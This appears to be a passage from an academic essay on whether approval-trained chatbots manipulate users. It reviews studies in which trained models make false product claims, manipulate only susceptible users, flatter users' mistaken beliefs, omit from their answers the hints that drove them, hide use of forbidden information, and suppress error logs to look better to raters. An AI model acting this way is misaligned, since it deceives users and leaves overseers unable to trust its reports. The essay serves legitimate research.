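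After training, the Llama 3 model made false claims about unknown product features in more than four fifths of cases, up from about a fifth. It said it didn't know in 9.7 per cent of the cases with no information, down from 62.3 per cent. When the information showed that a product lacked a feature, the model said the product had it in 67.9 per cent of cases, up from 11.8 per cent. Its claims became somewhat more accurate only when the product had the feature, where the rate of positive claims rose from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent. Liang and colleagues measured the overall link between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

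If the three kinds of case are equally common, as they were in the test, these figures imply that before training the assistant knew the feature was present in 73 per cent of the cases where it said "yes". After training this fell to 39 per cent, not much above the 33 per cent that would result from saying "yes" to every customer. A "no" remained about as informative to customers. The assistant knew the feature was absent in 79 per cent of the cases where it said "no", compared with 75 per cent before training. But "no" fell from 27 to 11 per cent of replies.

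The training weakened but did not quite eliminate the model's sensitivity to the facts. The odds of a false claim grew about 21-fold when the assistant had no information and about 16-fold when it had information that the feature was missing, so that information still limited the increase a little. This is roughly what one would expect if pretraining produced some responsiveness to reasons and the approval signal did nothing to maintain it.

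Liang and colleagues also studied vaguer faults, including empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. They report that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful. These results are harder to interpret than the ones from the shop, where product records show what was true. Human judges hardly agreed on which statements had the faults (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was between 0.03 and 0.18). The researchers used an AI judge instead, which matched the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

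The models learned from customers who couldn't check the claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on informed raters. It more closely resembles what happens when a company optimises for the thumbs-up that users give at the end of a chat.

### When only some users are easy to mislead

User approval also differs from paid annotators' approval because the model can learn from the conversation what sort of person will rate it. Chandna and colleagues treat the two as importantly different. They doubt that Wen's experiment is much evidence about annotator feedback, but accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

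In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful or manipulative answers. The models learned to direct harmful behaviour at these users and behave properly with the rest, even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. (This is not the Williams who applied Shea's account of function to chatbots.)

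This result undermines one defence of the inheritance view, that a large majority of sensible raters will outweigh the few who reward bad answers. The majority's ratings protect the other users only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. The ideal policy maximises the score separately for each prompt, and a conversation that reveals a susceptible user is a different prompt from one that reveals a careful user. The 98 per cent may therefore train the model to treat them well without affecting how it treats the other 2 per cent. A developer who tested the model only on typical users would see nothing wrong.

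The researchers also tried having another language model act as a judge and veto harmful answers during training. This helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The veto removes only the harmful answers that the judge recognises, and those it misses keep earning approval. The judge is in effect another rater with its own divergence cases.

The users and their weaknesses were simulated, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would reward such behaviour. But it shows that the average quality of raters can poorly predict what a model learns, because the model may learn something different from each kind of rater.

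### Reward models that prefer agreement

In the shop and in Wen's reading task, the approval signal was based on less evidence than somebody else had. Shapira and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, for which a reward model could in principle identify the correct answer. They took the questions from public collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. Sometimes the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adding that the answer is probably yes. Other times the user challenged the answer the model had already given and asked whether it was sure.

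For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 128 answers. They instructed it to support the user's view in 64, and to put factual accuracy first and correct the user in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers supporting the user's view had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model's earlier answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. It happened no less often with the larger reward models than with the smallest.

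A supporter of the inheritance view can point out that the reward models preferred correction on the other 60 to 70 per cent of prompts. Their human raters had taught them, or at least had not prevented them from learning, to score a correct answer above a pleasing one on most questions. In the constructed example from the mathematics of selection, this would correspond to values of *c* between 0.6 and 0.7. With *c* = 0.65 and the example's other numbers unchanged, the share of unsupported answers would fall from 30 to 23.3 per cent at β = 1, but would be 27.1 per cent at β = 4, pass 30 per cent at about β = 5.2, and approach 35 per cent as β grew without limit.

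The measurement has weaknesses that could push the figure in either direction. The agreeing and correcting answers were written under different instructions, so they may also have differed in style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or tone, and that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive manner. Using two models to write the answers doesn't solve this, since both received the same instructions. Some prompts also contain no clearly false belief to agree with. In one example they give, the user asks what the chatbot's favourite colour is and suggests blue.

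They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts according to whether the reward model favoured agreeing with the user's mistake or correcting it, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest.

This match is partly expected, because selecting answers with a reward model that prefers agreement will produce more agreement, and the covariance result guarantees something close to that. But the gap came from answers that one model wrote when told to agree or correct, while the selection used answers that another model gave without such instructions. The test therefore shows that the preference carried over from artificial answers to ordinary ones, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

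Shapira and colleagues also compared a version of Llama 3 before and after reinforcement learning on preferences, and the later version agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. The constructed example predicts the opposite at moderate pressure when *c* = 0.65. In the example, raters' correct preferences were twice as strong as their mistaken ones. In the real model, the reward gaps may have been larger on prompts where the reward favored agreement, or the starting model may have been more evenly split on those prompts. Either would give those prompts more weight. The two versions also differed by a whole stage of training, so the comparison can't show that a preference for agreement in the reward caused the increase.

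## Reasons for approving an answer and reasons given to its reader

Even if the inheritance view is right, and a chatbot warns the man with the sore back because raters who understood the danger to his kidneys approved of such warnings, the chatbot could still be manipulating him. Klenk's criterion depends on whether an aim or function of showing reasons to *him* explains the influence. The inheritance view is about the reasons that moved the raters. Raters can judge the man's reasons well without anyone aiming to show them to him, like the parents in Klenk's example who are sure their child has reason to obey and then use whatever works to make the child obey.

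In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) reads the criterion narrowly, so that only the influencer's motives count. An attempt to reveal reasons is then not manipulative even if it fails, while an attempt to do something else is manipulative even if it happens to reveal reasons. He compares this with deception, since someone who sets out to deceive may accidentally cause a true belief. On this reading, a good record of answers can't settle whether they are manipulative, because it doesn't show why training favoured them.

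### A correct answer without the reasons

Suppose the chatbot replies only, "No, take paracetamol instead." A rater who knows about the interaction has good reasons to approve, since the answer is right, short and easy to follow. The man learns what to do but not why. If he later runs out of paracetamol and finds some naproxen, a related painkiller that poses the same risk with lisinopril, he won't know to avoid it.

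People often take advice like this from doctors, and Klenk accepts that such trust can be legitimate. He criticizes the rival view that manipulation is influence that bypasses rationality, since testimony often bypasses rationality but is unlikely to be manipulation. A defender of the inheritance view can say the same about the bare answer, and argue that the man may legitimately trust it if competent raters have made the chatbot reliable.

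But Klenk uses testimony as a counterexample to somebody else's criterion and doesn't derive the exemption from his own. One can try to derive it from the fact that a doctor's word is itself evidence that ibuprofen is a bad idea. A doctor who says "no" in order to inform her patient therefore does reveal a reason to him, although not the pharmacological one. This depends on her intention to inform him. If she says "no" because the clinic earns more from paracetamol, the exemption no longer applies, even though her word may be just as accurate. So reliability alone isn't enough to extend the exemption to chatbots. It also matters whether training selected the bare answer because it informed people.

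The man also needs some grounds for trust. He can find out that his doctor has a licence and will answer for her mistakes, but he can't easily find out who rated answers about painkillers or what they knew. If the chatbot is reliable but he trusts it only because its answers sound confident, his trust is correct by luck.

### When the person convinced is not the person advised

A longer answer might explain that lisinopril lowers the pressure at which the kidneys filter blood, and that ibuprofen blocks the prostaglandins that would help to compensate. An annotator who trained as a nurse recognises this as correct, which is a good reason for her to prefer the answer. The man may not understand the explanation and may trust it only because it sounds expert.

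The annotator and the user may also differ in their circumstances. For example, a user asks whether to leave a secure job and retrain, and one answer emphasises how often people regret the chances they didn't take. An annotator with savings might find this convincing, and it may be a decent reason for her, but the user has debts he didn't mention. Whether something is a good reason for a choice depends partly on who is choosing, and the annotator knows only what the prompt includes about the user.

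One could reply that annotators can judge an answer on its reader's behalf, just as an editor can approve a textbook explanation by considering what pupils would understand. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. An annotator who follows that instruction would mark down the sentence about prostaglandins if a layman couldn't understand it, even though she could. Klenk's narrow reading also supports this reply, since a sincere attempt to inform the man isn't manipulative just because it misjudges what he knows.

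This reply depends on what the annotators were trying to do. An annotator who picks the answer that convinces her is not judging on anybody's behalf. The many people who shape a trained model, including annotators, engineers and managers, may also have different purposes. Klenk asks whose motives count in such cases but leaves the question open. He tentatively suggests that the aim of revealing reasons need not be the only or the main one, but that it must be a real cause of the choice of means, so that the influencer would have chosen the same means across a range of circumstances. For preference training, this would mean that annotators keep choosing answers that inform readers even when a smoother, less informative answer is available.

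Developers could avoid the mismatch by collecting approval from users. But users often know less than annotators about whether an answer is right, as in the simulated shop where customers could see only the prices.

### Explanations that did not produce the answer

An explanation that the reader understands may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. They often study "chain-of-thought", the reasoning steps a model writes before or alongside its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a hint that the answer to a problem was 4, and then produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. It also reports cases where the written steps contained a mistake but the final answer was right, so the model can't have reached it by following those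 steps.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning that reasoning models write out with the answers they show the user. He gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or information from a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the model's text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
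|---|---|
| Working and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases. The share of cases in which only the working mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. Models most often acknowledged the hint in both the working and the answer when they followed a professor (58.8 per cent of cases). To detect mentions, Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which misses paraphrases and can count words used for another purpose. The shares are therefore approximate, but keyword errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 55.4 and 0.5 per cent.

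These models had gone through several kinds of training, so Young's figures don't show that approval caused the omissions. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this more directly with small Llama models. They gave a model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution to each problem, and instructed it not to use the solutions. Before any further training, the model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the right solution in the prompt than with an unrelated one, so it was evidently using the book. But the share of explanations that admitted using the book differed by only 1.6 points. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, using a public reward model to choose among up to 16 answers per problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Training on the reward model's preferences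 had a similar effect. In seven of eight comparisons, the model came to depend more on the forbidden information without a matching increase in admissions.

This happened because the reward model scored an open admission as a breach of the instruction but couldn't detect a breach that the model didn't mention. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a human judge who sees only the text has the same problem.

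Raters may penalise honesty even without such an instruction. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model and asked it to compare pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which admitted that a cue in the prompt had influenced it. GPT-4o preferred the response without the admission in 63 to 71 per cent of comparisons, depending on which reasoning model wrote the responses. Some prompts asked for an unbiased answer, which might explain the preference, but it was as strong or stronger (69 to 82 per cent) for two cues without that request.

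This is a problem for the inheritance view because it can happen even when the rater in these comparisons is careful. "A professor suggested it" is usually weaker support for an answer than an argument from the facts, so a rater who responds to reasons will tend to prefer the response that contains the argument. Training on her sound preferences then teaches the model to give arguments, even when something else decided its answer.

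The evidence is mixed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that unfaithfulness doesn't justify rejecting written reasoning altogether, partly because a hint that the model never mentions may still affect the answer through the steps it writes. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), other researchers have found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The model has little need for written reasoning on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, since it can copy the answer.

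Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that doesn't rely on planted hints. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers showed a predictor, itself a language model, a question and another model's answer, and asked what that model would answer if one or two details changed. They then repeated this with the model's explanation included. The measure is

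gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Models' explanations of their answers helped predictors guess how the models would answer a related question. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. If predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 76 per cent with them, for example, the gain would be 0.06/0.30, or 20 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle of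 not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which again killed the men.

These were yes-or-no decisions on standardised descriptions, so the figures may not hold for open-ended advice. But the figures suggest that a model's explanations usually give some information about how it decides, though far from all of it.

How much this matters to the man depends on what he uses the explanation for. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and then list the textbook signs for her patient. The signs are good evidence even though they aren't how she reached the diagnosis. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly accepts that a plausible rationale can usefully communicate a possible reason without showing what drove the decision. The danger to the man's kidneys is a reason to avoid ibuprofen however the chatbot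 arrived at its warning.

The case would be different if he had written that he really hoped to keep taking ibuprofen, and the chatbot had agreed because of that hope but given him reasons about low doses. Those reasons might persuade him that the answer was based on pharmacology, even though the chatbot would have told someone who said they hoped to stop that they should. An unfaithful explanation does most harm when it hides an influence that would have made the reader trust the answer less.

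Klenk's criterion, though, concerns why an explanation was chosen over others, so an explanation isn't manipulative merely because the model composed it after the answer. The dermatologist's explanation isn't manipulative, because she chose the textbook signs to help her patient understand. But if a chatbot's explanations take the form they do only because raters found it impressive, they are manipulative by this criterion, even when every statement in them is true.

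### Rewarding answers that show their evidence

Developers can ask raters to reward answers that show their evidence. In an early attempt, WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write answers with references. Raters used those passages to judge the answers. DeepMind trained GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) to support its answers with exact quotations, and raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Chatbots that search the web now commonly link to their sources, and developers who use rubrics can reward a supporting source as a separate item.

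This addresses the bare answer directly. It also puts raters and users in a more similar position, since both can open the same page. If raters prefer answers that let readers see why, then by the argument from Shea's account of function, showing readers why can become part of the answers' function. Inheritance would then help with the charge of manipulation, because the model would inherit the raters' concern for the reader's reasons as well as their judgement of the facts.

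Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing instead of those that fairly represent the evidence. Klenk makes a similar point about organisations that explain their algorithms to the public. One organisation might use videos because they help people understand, and another because they win favour with users. On his view only the second manipulates, even if the videos are identical. A chatbot could likewise link to a leaflet about ibuprofen because it helps the reader understand or because it wins the reader's favour.

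The sources that support an answer also may not be what led the model to it. Ferreira and colleagues tried to address this by telling the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information, which made misleading explanations less common in their two test settings. Cheah and Siegel (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, went further and rewarded models for disclosing the factors that had affected their decisions, such as words the researchers had inserted into the prompt. Their results varied with the model and the set-up in ways they couldn't yet explain. To use either method, someone has to know which factor to change, which is easy when researchers have planted a solution but hard for an ordinary question about back pain.

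### What other criteria would say

Klenk's criterion is one of several, and a chatbot is less likely to count as manipulative under some of the others. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, in which a person changes their mind only if the evidence withstands their rational scrutiny. They define manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, follow Susser and colleagues in defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, whereas rational persuasion uses open argument that anyone can question. Klenk also discusses Cass Sunstein's view that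 influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection, and Robert Noggle's view that manipulation is an attempt to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

The table gives what seem to be the verdicts on the three ibuprofen answers, assuming in each case that the advice is correct.

| Manipulation is… | "No, take paracetamol" | Reason that only the annotator understands | Sound reasons that didn't produce the answer |
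|---|---|---|---|
| indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, unless training selected it to inform him | Yes, if it survived by impressing annotators | Yes, if chosen only to win approval |
| getting around his scrutiny | No, but not rational persuasion either | Only if it exploits his deference to experts | No, if the reasons hold up |
| hidden influence | No, he knows he is taking advice | Probably not | Only if it hides what would change his mind |
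| failure to engage reflection | To a large extent | To a large extent | Hardly |
| trickery | No | No, without intent to mislead | No, without intent to mislead |

The criteria disagree most clearly about the bare answer. Sunstein's view counts against it, and so does Klenk's unless the answer has the right history. Klenk would still reject Sunstein's verdict as too broad, because people often have good reasons for beliefs they haven't reflected on. Noggle's view almost never counts against a chatbot, because it requires an intention to trick. Akbulut and colleagues' definition has the same difficulty, because it includes the word "deliberately."

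In Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The researchers therefore distinguish harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it would be very unlikely to cover correct advice about ibuprofen, whatever made the chatbot give it.

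Scrutiny is the most usable of these standards for a reader, because he can apply it without knowing how developers trained the model. But he can scrutinise only what is in front of him, and the facts stated in the soothing answer would pass any check he made. Jones and Bergen mention such selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Klenk proposes comparing the answer with what the chatbot would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this man. That comparison exposes the omission immediately, but only to someone who already knows about the kidneys.

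## Whether indifference to reasons shrinks as raters improve

A rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril can't prefer an answer with a warning because of that interaction. Rater competence is how reliably a rater prefers the better-supported answer on a given kind of question, under the conditions in which she rates. Developers can raise it by hiring people who know more or by giving raters more time, sources and other help. Training should then include fewer divergence cases. It is less clear whether the model also becomes less indifferent to reasons or only makes fewer mistakes.

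### How often raters agree, and with whom

Measuring raters' competence directly requires knowing which answer the reasons favour, and most questions have no agreed record of this. Researchers therefore often measure how much raters agree with one another. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a collection in which four people compared each pair of answers, and 0.389 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

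Raters are sometimes inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who compared the same two answers in two sessions chose the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each participant had one settled preference and reported it equally reliably in both sessions, that reliability would be 80 per cent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such lapses mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but some disagreements aren't lapses. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what researchers need to understand, rather than as error in the data. For example, two pharmacists could know the same facts about ibuprofen and disagree about how much weight to give a man's pain.

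Developers can raise agreement between raters a great deal through quality control. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA's researchers removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings, out of up to five, that agreed most. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. They used the same kind of selection and also dropped comparisons on which even the three closest raters differed widely.

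This kind of selection alone can produce agreement. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping only those three would give a kappa of 1. The real raters used a finer scale and weren't guessing, but the final figure still measures the consistency of the remaining data more than the quality of the raters' judgement. The dropped comparisons probably include many where the reasons were hardest to weigh. Raters who all wrongly believed that taking ibuprofen with lisinopril was safe would also agree perfectly on the man's question.

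*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to the kind of question patients ask. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored those answers as more complete and accurate, but they trusted Gemini's more accurate answers more. The panel was tiny, but if ordinary users' ratings hardly distinguish one chatbot from another, a model can learn little about medical accuracy from them.

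Crowdworkers misread tone as well as facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts had judged dismissive in a set of support conversations. In 48 per cent of the conversations, at least one crowd annotator thought the dismissive reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. The typical annotator may have done better, since one such misreading was enough for a conversation to count. Expert judgments are imperfect too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on how far replies soothed the user and 0.69 on how far they reframed the problem, and the second figure could plausibly be as low as 0.39.

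### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated what drives raters' choices. They took 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict the choice from those features. Truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs and biases both raised an answer's chance of winning, though no single feature shifted that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but not always the strongest. The statistical model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in fresh data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons.

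Agreeing with the user is often the right thing to do, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less.

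| Claim the user made | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, comes from crowdworkers who chose between answers as if they had written the request. Votes in Chatbot Arena come from visitors judging answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The crowdworkers' figures are roughly what the inheritance view would predict, with a clear preference for agreement when a factual claim is valid and a weak one when a moral claim is invalid. The Chatbot Arena figures are closer to the divergence view. They also fit the conjecture by Shapira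 and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts are the most lenient towards agreement. But the collections also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the raters' role may not explain the whole difference.

The preference for agreement also changed as claims became more consequential, rising from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that even when raters have good reasons to reward agreement with valid claims, the model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward. The indiscriminate warning about ibuprofen is an example of the same problem with caution.

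Raters' own accounts of their choices are more flattering. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1 per cent of annotators' written justifications mentioned factors such as helpfulness and correctness, 5.9 per cent mentioned style, and 1.4 per cent mentioned agreement that would count as sycophantic. The paper attributes this to guidance that told annotators to attend to substance. That may be right, but few people who chose an answer because it agreed with them would say so, or even know it.

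The effect of polish is easier to see in how raters treat citations. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web and found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found a similar pattern over three rounds of evaluation, in which dense answers with many references scored well even when they contained errors that the evaluators missed.

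Not all raters are indifferent to reasons. On a site for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also influenced them less than it did voters in Chatbot Arena and Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.25 and 0.33. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but length still changed the estimated win rate by 21.4 points. People may judge more carefully on subjects they know or care about, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when a proposed examination would affect them.

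People sometimes prefer an answer they know is false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed crowdworkers two ChatGPT answers about a recent event and told them that in one the chatbot admitted it might not know and in the other it gave false information. Participants preferred the false answer in 69.6 per cent of 355 choices. In another experiment, 60.1 per cent of choices favoured an ordinary answer over a version that marked which statements were true and which were false. When participants also had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, the preference for the unmarked version fell to 51 per cent, but the preference for the false answer barely changed, at 68.25 per cent.

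Each participant made five choices, but the significance tests treated all the choices as independent, so the results are less certain than they look. Participants also said they found the unmarked text neater. Even so, they already had the relevant knowledge, so more of it wouldn't have changed these choices. They were asked which answer they preferred, and some may have taken that to mean which was nicer to read. A developer who wants approval to follow reasons may therefore get further by rewording the question than by changing the raters.

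### Evidence the rater cannot see

Apart from ability, a rater's competence also depends on conditions such as time, which the reading evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study lacked, and how much of the evidence the rater can see.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what the system did. She forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and tends to prefer whichever record suggests the better outcome, following the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model trained on her choices therefore learns how good each course of action looks to her.

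One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses error messages. An empty log could mean that the assistant never tried or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

Invented numbers show how this rewards concealment. Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater values a success at 3, no attempt at 0, a failure she is told about at −2 and a hidden failure at −4. An open assistant is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and one that hides its errors is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5. But suppose she thinks an empty log has only a 25 per cent chance of meaning a hidden failure. An empty log then seems worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1, which is better than a visible error, so the assistant that hides errors seems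 worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Training on her approval favours hiding errors unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50 per cent or more. In the researchers' simulations of this example, the assistant switched to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a rater who distrusts a silent log teaches the assistant to fill it with detail that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when what the rater sees depends only on what happened. If training on her approval then produces a policy that isn't truly the best, either she overestimates it more than she would the best policy, or it sacrifices real value to make her underestimate it less, or both.

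The rater in this model is limited only by a lack of evidence. She has consistent values and bases her preferences on her beliefs, so she is reason-sensitive in the sense used here.

A mistaken approval can still carry information about reasons if we know what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour, but a developer who knew what they believed could credit it to grasping the ball. Likewise, a rater who prefers the soothing answer because she thinks ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril has shown that she values the man's safety, and in principle training could keep that value and discard the mistake.

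This would let a model learn more about how raters respond to reasons than their choices alone convey. The idea remains mostly theoretical. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for what the rater couldn't see found it in three. But the second method needed an exact description of the rater's beliefs, and Lang and colleagues also show that even with one, her choices sometimes fit several incompatible accounts of what she values.

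### Expert raters, critiques and debate

The obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for programming questions. They encouraged raters to check claims on the web but forbade them to use language models. Reward models trained on the resulting annotations scored 82.4 per cent and 73.7 per cent on two standard tests, about ten points above the best earlier models. The new dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the raters' expertise can't explain all of the improvement.

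Access to sources doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies with people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one, participants discussed questions with the system, and some first had to consider its arguments for both possible answers. In the other, they researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is not easy to give such judges meaningful help. As the title suggests, one problem is that people who start from the system's answer may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

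AI systems can also point out flaws to the rater. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model-written critiques have helped people find errors in summaries and code, but the models also report problems that don't exist. The rater then has to judge the critique as well as the answer.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Debate should suit human judges if Mercier and Sperber are right that people are better at recognising a good argument than at coming up with one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. The improvement was largest, at 15.2 per cent, among participants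 whose prior beliefs were mainstream. If sceptics gain less, debate may be least helpful to the raters who most need help, such as those who think the warning about lisinopril is a myth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. Human judges corrected their views, and those who were less confident at the start gained more. Weaker AI judges did not correct theirs. The AI result seems to conflict with the main finding of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although that paper tests only whether debate gives a weaker judge better training labels than consultancy or seeing only the answer.

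### AI judges as raters

AI judges are cheap and don't tire, and on some tasks they agree with experts more than crowdworkers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both with the human coders of 14 papers. Mean agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.329 for the AI annotators and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, and the AI annotators were closer in 11 of the 14 papers. In *What Users Cannot See*, agreement between two AI judges and the experts' average ratings of emotional support was between 0.63 and 0.72. The COVID-19 study also gave AI judges the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debates, these judges were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

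AI judges have biases too. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picked the right answer only 86.0 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a test of such judgements, and that it prefers its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. AI judges are also more easily influenced by which answer comes first than Wang's human annotators were. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming an argument's source biased people's judgements of fallacies more than AI judges'. But the AI judges rated appeals to nature and to tradition as the most logical of the fallacies, so they might score an answer too highly if it recommends willow bark for back pain because it is natural, rather than because it contains a chemical relative of aspirin.

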